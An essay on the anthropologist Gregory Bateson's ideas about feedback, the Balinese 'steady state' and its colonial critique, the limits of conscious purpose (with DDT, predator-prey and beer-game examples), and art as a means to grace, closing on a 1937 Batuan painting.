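# Gregory Bateson on art, grace and the limits of conscious purpose

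## Bateson's work on feedback and on Bali before 1967

Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) was an English anthropologist and one of the first people to apply cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to human societies. In the late 1960s he argued that people using conscious, goal-directed thought notice only fragments of the closed loops of cause and effect on which life depends. He said such thought does harm when nothing corrects it, and he looked to art, religion and dreams to correct it. His main text on art's role is "Style, Grace, and Information in Primitive Art", a 1967 conference paper. Most of its ideas are older and came from fieldwork and engineering.

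In the 1930s Bateson worked among the Iatmul, a people of the Sepik River in New Guinea, and then in Bali with the American anthropologist Margaret Mead, whom he married in 1936. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, his collected essays, Bateson (1972) recalled that his book on the Iatmul had brought him to the edge of cybernetics, but he lacked the concept of negative feedback. In 1942, at a Macy Foundation conference, he met people who had that concept. After the war he joined the foundation's conferences on cybernetics, alongside the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann. He then moved into psychiatry, where he studied schizophrenia and disturbed communication within families. His obituary, *Gregory Bateson (1904-1980)* (1982), from the Institute for Intercultural Studies, also lists research on otters, octopuses and porpoises.

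### Circuits, homeostasis and runaway

Bateson's stock example of feedback was the governor of a steam engine. In the common design, two heavy balls hang from a shaft that the engine spins. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage reduces the supply of steam. The engine then slows, the balls drop, and the steam supply rises again. A circuit is a closed loop of this kind, in which an effect influences its own source.

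The governed engine shows homeostasis, the holding of one variable roughly steady by changes in others. Its speed stays nearly constant only because the steam supply keeps changing. If someone clamps the balls in one position, the speed will wander. If someone connects the linkage backwards, so that more speed brings more steam, the result is runaway, growth that feeds on itself because nothing in the circuit checks it. It ends when the steam runs out or the engine breaks.

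Bateson distinguished runaway circuits from self-correcting ones by their links. In a runaway circuit, an increase in A raises B, B raises C, and so on back to A. A self-correcting circuit has at least one link where an increase in one thing lowers the next. Strictly, the number of such links must be odd, since two reversals cancel out. A correction that arrives too late can push an engine's speed up when it is already rising, so the same parts may steady the engine or make its speed oscillate. Bateson also thought "governor" was a bad name, because the device responds to a speed that its own earlier action helped to produce, and no part of a circuit has one-sided control over the rest.

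Homeostasis is not always desirable. In Bateson's example, American society kept up its supply of alcohol under Prohibition by producing a new profession, the bootlegger, and the police then changed to deal with bootleggers. When repeal was discussed, one could expect the bootleggers, and possibly the police, to favour keeping the ban. Every runaway process stops somewhere, but whatever stops it may itself do damage. Human breathing responds to a build-up of carbon dioxide, which is relatively harmless, and so adjusts well before oxygen runs short. A diver who learns to ignore that signal risks continuing until lack of oxygen becomes dangerous.

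### Schismogenesis

Years before he had this vocabulary, Bateson had described runaway between people. He called it schismogenesis, a process in which rivalry or dependence escalates because each side's behaviour provokes more of the other's. In the symmetrical form both sides do the same thing, as when one group answers boasting with boasting. In the complementary form they do opposite things that fit together, as when submission invites assertiveness, which invites further submission. He thought that either form, if unrestrained, ends in hostility and the breakdown of the relationship. In the 1930s he believed the nations of Europe were far advanced in the symmetrical form.

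Bateson was already looking for what might restrain escalation, and one of his suggestions was that a little of one form, symmetrical or complementary, can steady the other. For example, a squire has a complementary and not always comfortable relationship with his villagers. If he plays in the village cricket match once a year, that small amount of open rivalry may help the relationship disproportionately.

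Bateson later tried to write schismogenesis in the style of Lewis Fry Richardson's 1939 equations for arms races. For rivalry, he made side A's rate of arming proportional to B − A, which is how far B is ahead, and did the same for B with the letters exchanged. For complementary relations he reversed the sign, making A's action proportional to A − B. The complementary formula behaves as he wanted, because whichever side is slightly ahead moves further ahead while the other falls back, and the gap grows exponentially. The rivalry formula, taken literally, does not escalate. If each side arms only in proportion to how far it is behind, the gap closes and the race stops at parity. Richardson's full equations can escalate because they weight the rival's arms separately from the burden of one's own. This happens when the response to the rival is strong enough to outweigh the burden. The mathematics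 therefore supports Bateson's idea less than he supposed, though the pattern he described is recognisable without it.

### The Balinese steady state

Bateson looked for schismogenesis in Bali and reported in "Bali: The Value System of a Steady State" (1949) that, with a few exceptions, it was absent. In the essay, he tries to describe a society without it.

Bateson drew part of his evidence from how Balinese mothers treated their children. A mother would typically start a small flirtation with her child, then let her attention wander just as the child flung its arms around her neck. If the child threw a tantrum, she watched with amusement or brushed the attack aside. Bateson inferred that children learned to distrust any exchange that builds towards a climax. He found the same lack of build-up in adult life. Balinese music developed through formal progressions and lacked the rising intensity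 of modern Western music. Two men who had quarrelled would register the quarrel at the office of the Rajah's local representative and agree that whoever spoke to the other first would pay a fine or make an offering. This kept the quarrel at the same level without reconciling them. Caste and the ranking of full citizens in the village council were rigid, so nobody could compete for a higher place.

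People treated money in a similar way. They were careful with small sums and then spent heavily on a ceremony. The few who steadily built up wealth seemed odd and somewhat dislikeable to their neighbours. The village treasury followed the rule that "the village does not lose", which required it to avoid losses but not to make gains. Dancers and musicians often accepted payment that did not cover their time and materials. Families took elaborate offerings of flowers and fruit to temple feasts, although they expected no benefit from the god for doing so and no punishment for staying away. People valued ritual and artistic activity for itself, for what Bateson called the "immediate and immanent satisfaction in performing beautifully, with everybody else".

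Bateson used von Neumann's theory of games to state the contrast exactly. Von Neumann's players pursue a single scale of value, in effect money. They are fully intelligent from the start, each play of the game has a finite number of moves, and a player can lose forever without going bankrupt or getting bored. Mammals, by contrast, need things that cannot replace one another, such as calcium and vitamins. An animal needs to keep each within tolerable limits rather than get as much as possible, because too much may harm it as surely as too little.

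On this view, having many values comes first, and what needs explaining is why anyone pursues only one. Bateson's answer was competition. He argued that once people recognise a situation as competitive, it inevitably reduces their many values to very simple terms, perhaps to a single scale. He asserted this more than he showed it, but the reasoning is easy to supply. A score decides who wins a contest, so competitors come to treat anything that doesn't count towards it as a hindrance. How much damage this does depends on how much of life the contest takes in. A chess player can care only about winning during a game and still have other values afterwards.

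He then built a model of Bali in stages. He started with competing players who could be ruined, and added an umpire who was allowed to change the rules to prevent ruin. The umpire would be in more or less continual conflict with the players, because they wanted to maximise something and the umpire wanted to stop any one variable from being pushed too far. Next, he replaced the umpire with a council of all the players, who protected the system in council but competed at home. Finally, he gave them habits and surroundings that favoured steadiness at home as well. Bateson thought the result was roughly Bali. He compared it to a tightrope walker, who stays up only by constantly moving the pole, and this gave him a partial explanation of why a society with so little striving was so busy.

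Bateson acknowledged exceptions, among them the steeply rising fines that a village imposed on anyone who defied it. He said he could not quantify his impression that Balinese carving showed a preoccupation with balance. He also wrote that a systematic account of how Balinese society corrected itself still needed more detailed study.

### The colonial objection

Bateson and Mead arrived in Bali in 1936, less than thirty years after the Dutch had finished conquering the island. Ariani and Paramitha, of the history programme at Udayana University, describe a colonial policy called *Baliseering* ("Balinisation"), which shaped how Balinese culture was represented in order to consolidate Dutch rule. In *Bali's other face*, a review of the historian Geoffrey Robinson's *The Dark Side of Paradise* (1995), Witton summarises Robinson's argument that the Dutch of the 1920s, fearing communism and nationalism,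 restored "traditional" customs, religious practices and laws, and in some cases created them. They also reinstated the old ruling families as guarantors of harmony. The results included landlessness, poverty and conflict, and Robinson's account continues to the massacres of 1965.

Bateson counted fixed rank and the registering of quarrels at the Rajah's office among the things that kept Balinese society stable. If the Dutch had rebuilt the authority of the Rajahs, colonial government was partly responsible for the steadiness he saw. His evidence on war is open to the same doubt. Villagers told him that an enemy who found a ditch around your house would not fight, but they said this in the late 1930s, after Dutch rule had ended the wars between Balinese kingdoms. He did mention that one of those kingdoms had earlier conquered the neighbouring island of Lombok, and that nobody had investigated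 the psychology of that militarism.

Pollmann (1990), in *Margaret Mead's Balinese*, brought the charge against Bateson and Mead by name. Four years earlier she had interviewed I Made Kaler, their Balinese research assistant. The anthropologist Amrina Rosyada, who studies Kaler's part in the fieldwork, recounts the interview in a forum with Babintseva and three other scholars. Kaler knew that the calm that attracted his employers so much was a colonial construction, but he could not safely tell them so because the Dutch police might have harmed him and them. Rosyada warns against taking such silence for agreement. Kaler's testimony is damaging because Bateson and Mead learned about Bali partly through him, although it was published half a century after the events.

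The defences are partial, and neither shows that Balinese society kept itself steady by its own means. Sullivan (2009), in *Of External Habits and Maternal Attitudes*, draws on Mead's unpublished papers to show that she did think about conquest, "pacification" and plantation labour as forces that could pull a society apart. He concedes that she did not develop the point as far as some readers would like. Ness (2008), in *Bali, the Camera, and Dance*, defends the close filmed study of bodily practice, which she calls an extraordinary advance in the understanding of human performance.

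Bateson notes in his essay that the ordinary Balinese expression for the time before white men came was "when the world was steady". He took it as another sign of how much the Balinese cared about balance, and it may well be. But it also means that the people he was describing placed the steady state in the past, before the colonial order in which he observed it.

His accounts of ceremony, music and thrift could still be accurate, but his explanation is weaker because he could not distinguish a society that does not generate runaway from one in which an outside power was suppressing it. The essay is therefore more useful to his later argument as a model of how people might live without maximising anything than as evidence that a whole society did.

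### The 1967 conference

Bateson returned to the subject of Bali in his 1967 paper, which uses a painting made in the village of Batuan in 1937 as its example. The paper was for a symposium at Burg Wartenstein, a castle in Austria, from 26 June to 5 July. Raymond Firth, Anthony Forge and Robert Goldwater organised the symposium. The Wenner-Gren Foundation's record of the meeting, *Primitive Art and Society*, lists fourteen participants, most of them anthropologists and museum scholars.

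"Primitive art" was the period's term for the art of small-scale and tribal societies, chiefly in Africa, Oceania and the Americas. Most scholars have since dropped it because it implies that living peoples are at an early stage of development, with Europe the most advanced, and because it groups traditions that have little in common except that Europeans once ranked them low.

At the conference the Cambridge anthropologist Edmund Leach asked how the art of one culture can have meaning or validity for critics raised in another. The question was awkward for people who had spent years showing how local such meanings are. Nancy Munn had studied what a circle stands for in the art of the Walbiri of central Australia, and Forge had done the same among the Abelam of New Guinea. The meanings they found hardly overlap. Yet European painters and collectors who knew none of these meanings had admired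 carvings from Africa and the Pacific for decades. Bateson replied that viewers may recognise across cultures how well the parts of a mind are integrated, even when they do not understand the story in the picture.

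## The argument of 1967 and 1968 that conscious purpose sees only parts of circuits

Bateson's reply to Leach assumed that the parts of a mind can work together well or badly. He explained how consciousness gets in the way of their integration in three texts from 1967 and 1968. One is the art paper itself. Another is "Conscious Purpose versus Nature", a lecture to the Dialectics of Liberation conference in London. (*Steps to an Ecology of Mind* dates the lecture to August 1968, but the conference met in July 1967.) The last is "Effects of Conscious Purpose on Human Adaptation", his position paper for another Burg Wartenstein conference, which he chaired in July 1968. Together they make one argument:

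1. No mind can be conscious of everything that happens in it, because reporting on its workings takes further workings, which would need reports of their own.
2. What reaches consciousness is therefore a selection, and purpose does much of the selecting. People mostly notice what bears on what they want.
3. Purposive thinking runs in a line. Someone who wants D, and knows that B leads to C and C leads to D, does B.
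4. Minds, societies and ecosystems consist of circuits. People who think in lines pick out pieces of these circuits, which Bateson called arcs, and mistake them for simple lines from cause to effect. They then try to change one thing without understanding what was holding it steady.
5. Modern technology gives these mistakes the force to wreck a society or its surroundings, and so do companies and other bodies that pursue a single purpose.

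In the art paper, Bateson concluded that purposive reason unaided by art, religion, dreams and the like is "necessarily pathogenic and destructive of life". He said it lacks wisdom, by which he meant sensing the whole system of circuits and being guided by it. In 1968 he wrote, more guardedly, that people tend not to notice circuits insofar as purpose determines what they are conscious of.

### The television set

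Bateson asked his readers to imagine a television set that shows on its screen all the workings of its own parts, including the parts that produce this display. An engineer has to add circuitry to report on any part, and then more circuitry to report on what was added, and so on without end. In the lecture he also said that each addition would lower the percentage of events reported.

Adding reports doesn't always reduce the share of parts that the screen covers. Suppose a television set has 1,000 parts and its screen reports on 100 of them, or 10%. If an engineer adds ten reports, each of which needs five new parts that go unreported, the screen covers 110 of 1,050 parts, or about 10.5%. The share falls only if each new report needs more than ten new parts, or more than a hundred if the screen started with 1% of the parts. Bateson believed that consciousness covers very little of the mind,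 so his claim holds only if each new report needs a very large number of new parts. He didn't estimate how many.

His more modest claim, that no television set could show all of its own workings, still holds, and a simpler argument supports it. A device with ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible settings. If three of the switches serve as its screen, the screen can show only eight pictures, so each picture corresponds on average to 128 settings of the whole device, which nobody could tell apart by looking at the screen. The screen could show everything only if the other seven switches did nothing that it didn't already show, and a brain does not work that way.

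Bateson inferred that organisms have to use consciousness sparingly and leave whatever they can to habit. A lion needn't think about the fact that zebras are food, but it must attend to how a particular zebra is dodging.

An incomplete report does no harm by itself, however. A steam engine's governor can regulate the engine by responding to speed alone. So the argument depends mostly on how purpose selects what people notice.

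### Why consciousness is not like the tip of an iceberg

Bateson denied that anyone can infer what the rest of the mind is like from its conscious part, as one can guess what the rest of an iceberg is made of from its top. He agreed with Freud that people keep painful memories out of consciousness, but thought this would only make them too optimistic. A more serious problem, in his view, was that conscious thoughts come from scattered places in a network and leave out the connections that close its loops.

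This seems to conflict with an earlier passage in the same paper, where Bateson gives the arc of a drawn circle as an example of a part from which one *can* guess the rest. He does not explain the difference, but a drawn arc is visibly curved, whereas a piece of a causal loop looks the same as a piece of a straight chain. "B causes C, and C causes D" is true whether or not D goes on to affect B. To find the loop, a person has to keep watching or look somewhere else, and someone who has just obtained D often has no reason to do either.

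Medicine was Bateson's main illustration. Doctors wanted to get rid of polio, Jonas Salk and others found a vaccine, and money and attention moved on to cancer. Bateson thought medicine had in this way become a "bag of tricks", some of them very valuable, with little understanding of the body as a self-correcting whole. The harms he listed included parasites that had become immune to antibiotics. He remarked that the physiologist Walter Cannon had written a book called *The Wisdom of the Body*, but nobody had written one on the wisdom of medical science.

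Cannon's work is awkward evidence for this claim, since he taught at Harvard Medical School and coined the term homeostasis. Antibiotics are a better example. A drug kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, so heavy use gradually makes it less effective, and a doctor who watches only the individual patient won't see this happening. But medical scientists did see it, and Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture.

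Bateson could not say in any detail how purpose selects what reaches consciousness. He used his own lecturing as an example, saying that he noticed who was listening and who understood because he wanted people to hear him. In 1968 he wrote that very little was known about the rules of selection, that "purpose" and "attention" still needed defining, and that the effects of consciousness on the rest of the mind were almost unknown.

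The argument has a gap. Everyday experience shows that people notice what they want to notice, but not that purpose hides circuits in particular, because finding a circuit can itself be the purpose. For example, an engineer who wants to stop a machine from oscillating will look for the loop.

### DDT and the predator–prey model

Bateson's best-known example is the insecticide DDT. If you kill enough insects, he wrote, the birds that eat them may starve, and you will then need more DDT to kill the insects that the birds no longer eat. He thought the birds would more likely die in the first round from eating poisoned insects.

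The simplest mathematical model of predators and prey, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised separately in the 1920s, can test both versions. Let N be the number of insects and P the number of predators, and let N' and P' be the rates at which these numbers change:

N' = N(r − aP)

P' = P(bN − m)

Here r is the rate at which insects multiply when nothing eats them, a measures how well predators catch them, b measures how much eating insects adds to the number of predators, and m is the rate at which predators die without food. Both populations hold steady when P = r/a and N = m/b. With r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.01 and m = 0.5, the steady populations are 10 predators and 50 insects. The steady number of insects depends only on b and m, which describe the predators.

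Now add a spray that kills both at a rate s:

N' = N(r − s − aP)

P' = P(bN − m − s)

The steady values become N = (m + s)/b and P = (r − s)/a. With s = 0.25 there are 75 insects and 7.5 predators, so spraying has raised the number of insects by half. This illustrates Volterra's principle that killing predators and prey together, each in proportion to its numbers, favours the prey. Volterra found it while trying to explain the opposite case, in which predatory fish made up more of the Adriatic catch when the First World War reduced fishing.

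A farmer would not notice this at first, because the numbers in the model circle around the steady values without settling on them, and the steady values are averages over each cycle. If spraying begins when there are 50 insects and 10 predators, the insects first fall to about 44, then climb to about 118 before falling again. Anyone who looked only at the initial fall would conclude that the spray worked, which is the sort of mistake Bateson had in mind.

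Bateson's two versions have different results. If the spray kills only insects, the predators go hungry and their average falls to 7.5, but the insects still average 50. Poison has replaced some of the predators, and the farmer has gained nothing. The insects' average rises only if the spray kills predators directly, as in the version Bateson thought more likely. Even in this model, a farmer who kills insects faster than they can breed (s greater than r) will wipe them out.

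Something similar happened in California's citrus groves in the 1940s. Since the late 1880s an imported Australian ladybird, the vedalia beetle, had controlled a pest, the cottony cushion scale. When growers sprayed DDT against other insects, the beetles died, and the scale, which largely survived the spray, returned in large numbers. The growers had acted on one arc of a circuit, as Bateson would have predicted, but entomologists then found the rest of it through ordinary purposive science.

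### The beer game

The DDT story shows what can happen when people overlook a loop. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, used a game to test how readily they do so. Four players run a supply chain for beer as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill the orders that reach them and decide how much to order or, at the factory, to brew. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Every case in stock costs the team $0.50 a week and every case owed to a customer costs $1.00. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week. Only the retailer sees this demand, and the players may not confer.

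This small change set off large swings. On average, retailers' orders peaked at 15 cases a week and factories' at 32. Sterman could not calculate the best possible play, so he used a computer to find the best version of a simple ordering rule that relied on the same information as the players. The rule cost $204 a game, while the teams averaged $2,028. Perfect play could not have cost more than the rule. His results come from 11 of 48 games, played by 44 people, including students and senior executives. He dropped the other games because of bookkeeping errors. The worst teams tended to make more of these errors, so the results make the players look slightly better than they were.

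The players' main mistake was to forget the orders already on their way. Sterman compares it to ordering another dinner each time the waiter passes because you are still hungry. He estimated that players accounted for only about a third of their outstanding orders. They kept ordering while they were short, and then the orders all arrived at once.

Afterwards most of them blamed the customers. When asked to sketch customer demand, they typically drew a steep rise followed by a collapse, although demand had changed once and then stayed constant. Bateson had described this reaction in his London lecture, in a parable about two apes in a garden. They learn to stack boxes to reach an apple, get carried away with planning, and ruin the soil. Adam, one of the apes, decides that God is vengeful. Bateson meant that when people act on what seems like common sense and end up in a mess, they blame either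 themselves or the rest of the system, and don't see that they are part of the system that produced it.

A lack of information does not seem to fully explain the swings in players' orders. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told everyone that weekly demand was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 8, and left this written on a board. Orders still became more variable at 27 of the 33 links between one player and the next. In a second experiment, with new players, they also provided a chart of everybody's stock. The swings shrank, chiefly for distributors and factories, but orders still became more variable at 23 of 33 links. All 44 players without the chart and 42 of the 44 with it gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock.

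In *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*, Wu and Katok (2005) found that orders became significantly steadier when players first got hands-on experience and then worked out a team strategy together.

These experiments support Bateson on how strong the tendency is, because capable people with a clear goal mishandled a fairly simple loop. But they count against the word "necessarily", because the rule that beat the players is arithmetic that anyone could do on paper. The rule did better largely because it counted the beer already on order.

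### Technology and companies

Bateson expected the objection that people have lived with conscious purposes for a million years. He answered that they had never before had such effective machinery, and his examples included pesticides, weapons and transport. In 1968 he wrote that most organisms have adapted by changing themselves, whereas humans change their surroundings, and that technology was rapidly increasing their power to do so.

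In *Conscious Purpose in 2010*, a defence of the 1968 paper, Guddemi (2010) explains why this power might also make people less observant. He defines power as a relation in which one side has to adapt to the other more than the reverse. People with great power over their environment feel little immediate pressure from it, so they can ignore its signals for longer. This applies especially to those who draw on many regions for what they need, because damage in any one region barely affects their daily lives.

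Bateson also worried about companies, political parties, unions and nations. In law many of these have something like the status of persons, but he called them "aggregates of parts of persons". When a Mr Smith enters the boardroom, his colleagues expect him to think only about the company's purposes. Mercifully, Bateson added, Mr Smith can't entirely do this. In the Bali essay Bateson had blamed competition for reducing many values to one, and here institutions do the same to their members.

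Guddemi applies the point to directors' legal duty to act in shareholders' interests. Companies have used this duty to justify taking no more care of the environment than regulations demand. He also argues that subordinates learn to adapt to their superiors, so the organisation loses the independent judgement of the people best placed to notice trouble.

This part of the argument doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness, because the rules of the boardroom narrow what Mr Smith may consider, whatever his brain is like. But people can change rules. A legislature that taxed pollution or changed directors' duties would be using conscious purpose to close a feedback loop that the company had left open.

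### What "unaided" can save

Volterra's equations, Sterman's ordering rule and cybernetics itself all came from conscious, purposive reasoning about whole circuits. If purposive thought could never grasp a circuit, Bateson could not have made his argument. This is the main objection to the word "necessarily", and he partly granted it. In the London lecture he recommended humility because of the scientific discovery that a part can never control the whole. In a lecture of 1966 he hoped that cybernetics would lead to a more human outlook, though he warned that people could misuse it. He pointed to governments that were using game theory and computers to choose their next move in international politics. By acting on the results, they committed themselves further to the rules they had fed into the computer, when he thought the rules themselves needed changing.

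A defender can point to the word "unaided", but how much this helps depends on what counts as aid. If science counts, the claim is true but nearly empty, since it means only that thinking does harm when nothing corrects it. If only art, religion, dreams and the like count, Volterra looks like a counterexample. One could reply that Volterra dreamed like everyone else and so was never unaided, but then nobody is, and the claim can't be tested on people. It would be possible to test whether people handle circuits worse the more narrowly they keep to a purpose. The beer game gives some support to a claim of that kind, but none to the claim that unaided purpose necessarily does harm.

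Bateson's case is stronger where it distinguishes knowing about a circuit from being guided by it. The players who could see everyone's stock on a chart mostly carried on as before, and the extra information did little to change what they took into account.

Guddemi draws on more recent neuroscience to defend Bateson's claim that consciousness is limited. He cites Bernard Baars, who compares consciousness to a theatre in which a spotlight of attention falls on selected information and makes it available to the rest of the mind. This fits Bateson's view that consciousness is selective and serves action, but it fits less well with his view that consciousness breaks up the unity of the mind, because in Baars's theory the theatre lets separate parts of the mind exchange information. Baars also lists error detection among the functions of consciousness.

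Guddemi also relies on Iain McGilchrist, who argues that the brain's left hemisphere provides narrow attention for getting things, while the right provides broad watchfulness. Even if McGilchrist is correct, a person can be conscious while attending in either way, so his argument would support a warning against narrow attention but not against conscious purpose as such.

Guddemi would also update Bateson's picture of nature by replacing "homeostatic" with a looser term, because ecologists such as C. S. Holling describe ecosystems that have several possible steady states and can shift abruptly between them. This change does little to weaken Bateson's argument, which requires only that effects feed back on their causes.

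He answers the objection from modelling by saying that social and ecological systems are too complex for people to work out from any model what to do in each instance. He quotes the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who held that knowledge can never replace respect as a guide to dealing with ecosystems. Every model does leave things out. The insect equations above, for example, omit the evolution of resistance to DDT. But a farmer who knows that the model is incomplete has a good reason to keep counting insects after spraying, and can do so deliberately.

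## The 1967 account of how art corrects the conscious view

A farmer who keeps counting insects is using deliberate thought to correct the faults of deliberate thought. Bateson wanted a different remedy, and in the art paper he looked for it in grace, a term he took from the novelist Aldous Huxley. Huxley used to say that the quest for grace was humanity's central problem. He believed he was using the word as the New Testament does, but he explained it in his own way. He argued that animals have a simplicity that people have lost through deceit, self-deceit, purpose and self-consciousness. God, he said, is more like the animals than like people, because God cannot deceive and is free of internal confusion.

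Bateson redefined grace as the integration of the parts of the mind, especially its conscious and unconscious levels. He borrowed Pascal's saying that the heart has reasons which reason does not perceive, and held that grace requires integrating the two sets of reasons. This rules out a simple return to animal innocence, because a person who acted with no conscious thought would have nothing to integrate. Bateson thought a culture that crassly preferred either total consciousness or total unconsciousness was unlikely to produce great art. He described art as part of the quest for grace, sometimes expressing ecstasy at partial success and sometimes rage at failure.

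Bateson's reply to Leach relied on this definition, and he added that viewers may recognise failed integration in foreign art as well as success. He argued by analogy that a cat's physical grace is very different from a horse's, yet a person who has neither can judge both. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because someone looking at a carving can't check a judgement about the carver's mind in the way that anyone can check a judgement about a cat's movement by seeing whether it lands on its feet. Europeans who admired African carvings may have recognised integration, or they may have liked bold shapes that were new to them.

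### The code and the slash mark

Bateson then asked in what form a work of art could contain information about the artist's mind. He wanted to study the code, meaning the rules by which an artist turns something seen or imagined into wood or paint, including style, material, composition, rhythm and skill. He set aside the story in the picture, which is the part people can most easily put into words. His example was Trafalgar Square, where he thought statues of eagles or bulldogs would have conveyed much the same message about the British Empire as the lions do, whereas wooden lions would have conveyed a very different one.

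Bateson explained what anyone could learn from a code by defining meaning in terms of guessing. He imagined a "slash mark" dividing any collection of things or events. If an observer who sees only one side can guess what is on the other better than chance, the collection contains redundancy, and the visible side has meaning about the hidden one. In English prose, for example, H makes up about 6% of all letters but roughly a third of those that follow a T. Someone who has just seen a T can therefore guess H with much more success than someone guessing H at random.

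The slash can fall inside a picture, where one patch of leaves helps a viewer guess the next, or between the picture and the rest of the painter's culture. Bateson used the same test to separate words from pictures. No part of the sentence "It's raining" corresponds to a particular part of the rain, but some divisions in a drawing of rain match divisions in the rain itself. He called the drawing's code iconic.

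The test requires more evidence than Bateson supplied. To know how often H follows T, one has to count many Ts. To know that a painting's style has meaning, in this sense, about how well the painter's mind is integrated, one would have to guess this for many painters from their work and then check the guesses by other means. Bateson had a large collection of paintings to start from, but the paper contains no such comparison.

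### What the unconscious contains

Bateson drew his picture of the unconscious from four sources. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had argued that the better an organism knows something, the less conscious it is of knowing it, because the knowledge becomes habit. Adalbert Ames, who designed optical illusions, had shown that people build their three-dimensional view of the world by processes they neither notice nor control. Bateson took from Freud and his follower Otto Fenichel the theory that dreams are metaphors with a code of their own, called primary process. He also took from Freud the idea of repression, which pushes painful memories into the unconscious.

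Bateson thought that habit, the hidden work of perception and primary process were all necessary, because a mind, like the television set, cannot report on everything it does. For practical purposes, a person needs to know what she sees but not how she sees it. Only repression might be dispensable, though he saw some advantage in "keeping the skeleton off the dining room table". He therefore rejected Freud's "Where id was, there ego shall be", which he took to mean that people would be better off making the unconscious conscious.

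The drawback of this economy is that knowledge becomes hard to inspect once it sinks into habit. Bateson said this happens mostly to general knowledge about relationships, the premises from which people draw their conscious conclusions. Someone with a bad premise may therefore keep drawing bad conclusions without being able to find the source.

Following Fenichel, Bateson described primary process as having no negatives, tenses, grammatical moods or "as if" to mark a metaphor. He added that it is about relationships and leaves open who or what is related. A dream about a dog that won't come when called might concern a child or a lover, and only the relation would stay the same. Freud had supposed that the mind translates unacceptable thoughts into this form to avoid waking the dreamer. Bateson thought this was backwards as a general account, because most unconscious knowledge had never been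 in any other form. He considered consciousness the mysterious part, and similarly saw prose as poetry stripped down to fit logic.

He also claimed that any animal limited to iconic communication must work in this way. Two dogs that want to agree not to fight have no sign for "not". They can mention fighting only by baring their teeth, so they scuffle, discover that neither means to kill, and can then be friends. This fits poorly with Bateson's 1950s essay on play, which described monkeys signalling to each other that their nips were not real bites. If animals can mark an action as pretend, they have something close to an "as if". Bateson himself mentioned a further weakness, that the list of features came from psychoanalysts' experience of interpreting dreams and so is only as good as their interpretations.

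### Skill, practice and Isadora Duncan

Skill links the unconscious to art. People can lie in words, so a listener also attends to the speaker's face and voice, which are harder to control. Bateson thought skill was trustworthy in a similar way. Nobody can draw a perfect reindeer freehand just by deciding to, so a person who does it shows that he knows a great deal that he could not put into words. Bateson called this a message *about* the unconscious, and doubted that it was a message *from* the unconscious, as a symptom might be.

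He used van Gogh's painting of a chair to explain the difference. Bateson suggested that van Gogh was showing viewers another way of seeing that they also had in them. He rejected the explanation that van Gogh painted the chair crooked because he saw it that way. If that were true, an accurate painting of the chair would have looked crooked to him too, and he would have had no reason to distort it. He also couldn't have guided his brush so precisely with such eyes. Alcohol and drugs can also distort how the world looks, but they don't increase anyone's skill, and Bateson held that there is no art without skill.

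Practice makes the artist better at what he does but, because it forms habits, less aware of how he does it. If he is trying to convey something about the unconscious part of his performance, practice also changes what he is trying to convey. Bateson compared him to someone reporting his position on an escalator that moves because of his efforts to report it. Bateson wrote that the task is clearly impossible, but that "some people do it very prettily".

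Hori, who applies these ideas to the teaching of traditional arts in *Reconstruction of the Process of Acquisition, Mastery, and Transmission of Skills in the Arts*, points out that a pupil's mistakes sink into habit along with everything else. A skilled performer's habits also resist disturbance, so they protect the mistakes. The teacher has to bring the fault into the open, often with carefully chosen words. Hori leaves it to later research to test this account against real lessons, but most people who have learned an instrument will recognise it. In such cases conscious thought corrects the unconscious, the reverse of the correction that Bateson's paper is mostly about.

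Bateson discussed a remark by the American dancer Isadora Duncan twice, and he changed his mind about it. In the 1967 version, Duncan said that if she could tell you what a dance meant, "there would be no point in dancing it". Bateson preferred to read this as meaning that words would falsify what the dance conveys, because ordinary prose implies that a message is fully conscious and voluntary, and hers was partly unconscious. He thought most people would instead take her to mean that words would have been quicker and clearer.

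In a 1970 lecture, Bateson quoted Isadora Duncan as saying "If I could say it, I would not have to dance it", and remarked that she "was talking nonsense", because her dance was about combinations of saying and moving. This was only a small change in his view, since in 1967 he had already suggested that her message might be about the "interface between conscious and unconscious". The later view fits his definition of grace better, because if art integrates the levels of the mind, a dancer who sets dancing against saying leaves one of those levels out.

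### The painting from Batuan

Anthropologists had often used art as evidence of what sort of person made it. Bateson proposed asking what correction towards wisdom a person might achieve by making or viewing a particular work. His one extended example was a picture of a cremation procession setting out, painted in 1937 by Ida Bagus Djati Sura of the village of Batuan. Scholars now usually spell the name Jatasura. According to BASAbaliWiki's *Ida Bagus Made Djatasoera*, he lost his father at twelve, inherited no land, never went to school, and worked on coffee plantations before he studied painting. He was Bateson and Mead's favourite artist.

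Bateson began with the leaves in the background, which he said were among the first things a Batuan painter looked at in another's work. The artist draws each leaf in pencil and goes over the outline tightly in black ink. He then covers the leaf with a pale wash, lets it dry, and adds smaller and smaller washes, each inside the last. The leaf ends up almost white at the rim and darkens in steps towards the centre. A "good" picture has up to five or six washes on every leaf. This one has three or four, so it isn't especially good by that standard.

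This kind of evenness did not greatly impress Bateson, who compared it to a well-laid-out field of turnips. Its value is that it makes variation noticeable. A viewer who has seen that the painter can keep a whole area of leaves uniform will take a change in the next area as deliberate. A violinist must also control the quality of her notes before she can vary it for musical effect. This is the most convincing part of the paper. It follows from the definition of redundancy, since a departure from a pattern can be informative only to someone who expected the pattern to continue. Readers can also check it by looking at the picture.

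Bateson then turned to the composition. The scene fades into darkness at the edges and has no open spaces. In the lower half, a crowd of men swirls upwards around the cremation tower. In the upper half, women with offerings on their heads are so perfectly balanced that the musicians, who are supposed to be walking, seem at first glance to be sitting. Western viewers expect the stable part of a picture to be at the bottom. The tower fills almost a third of the picture but barely stands out from its background, and the coffin, just below the centre, does not catch the eye. Bateson concluded that the painter had played down the subject to stress the contrast between turbulence and serenity.

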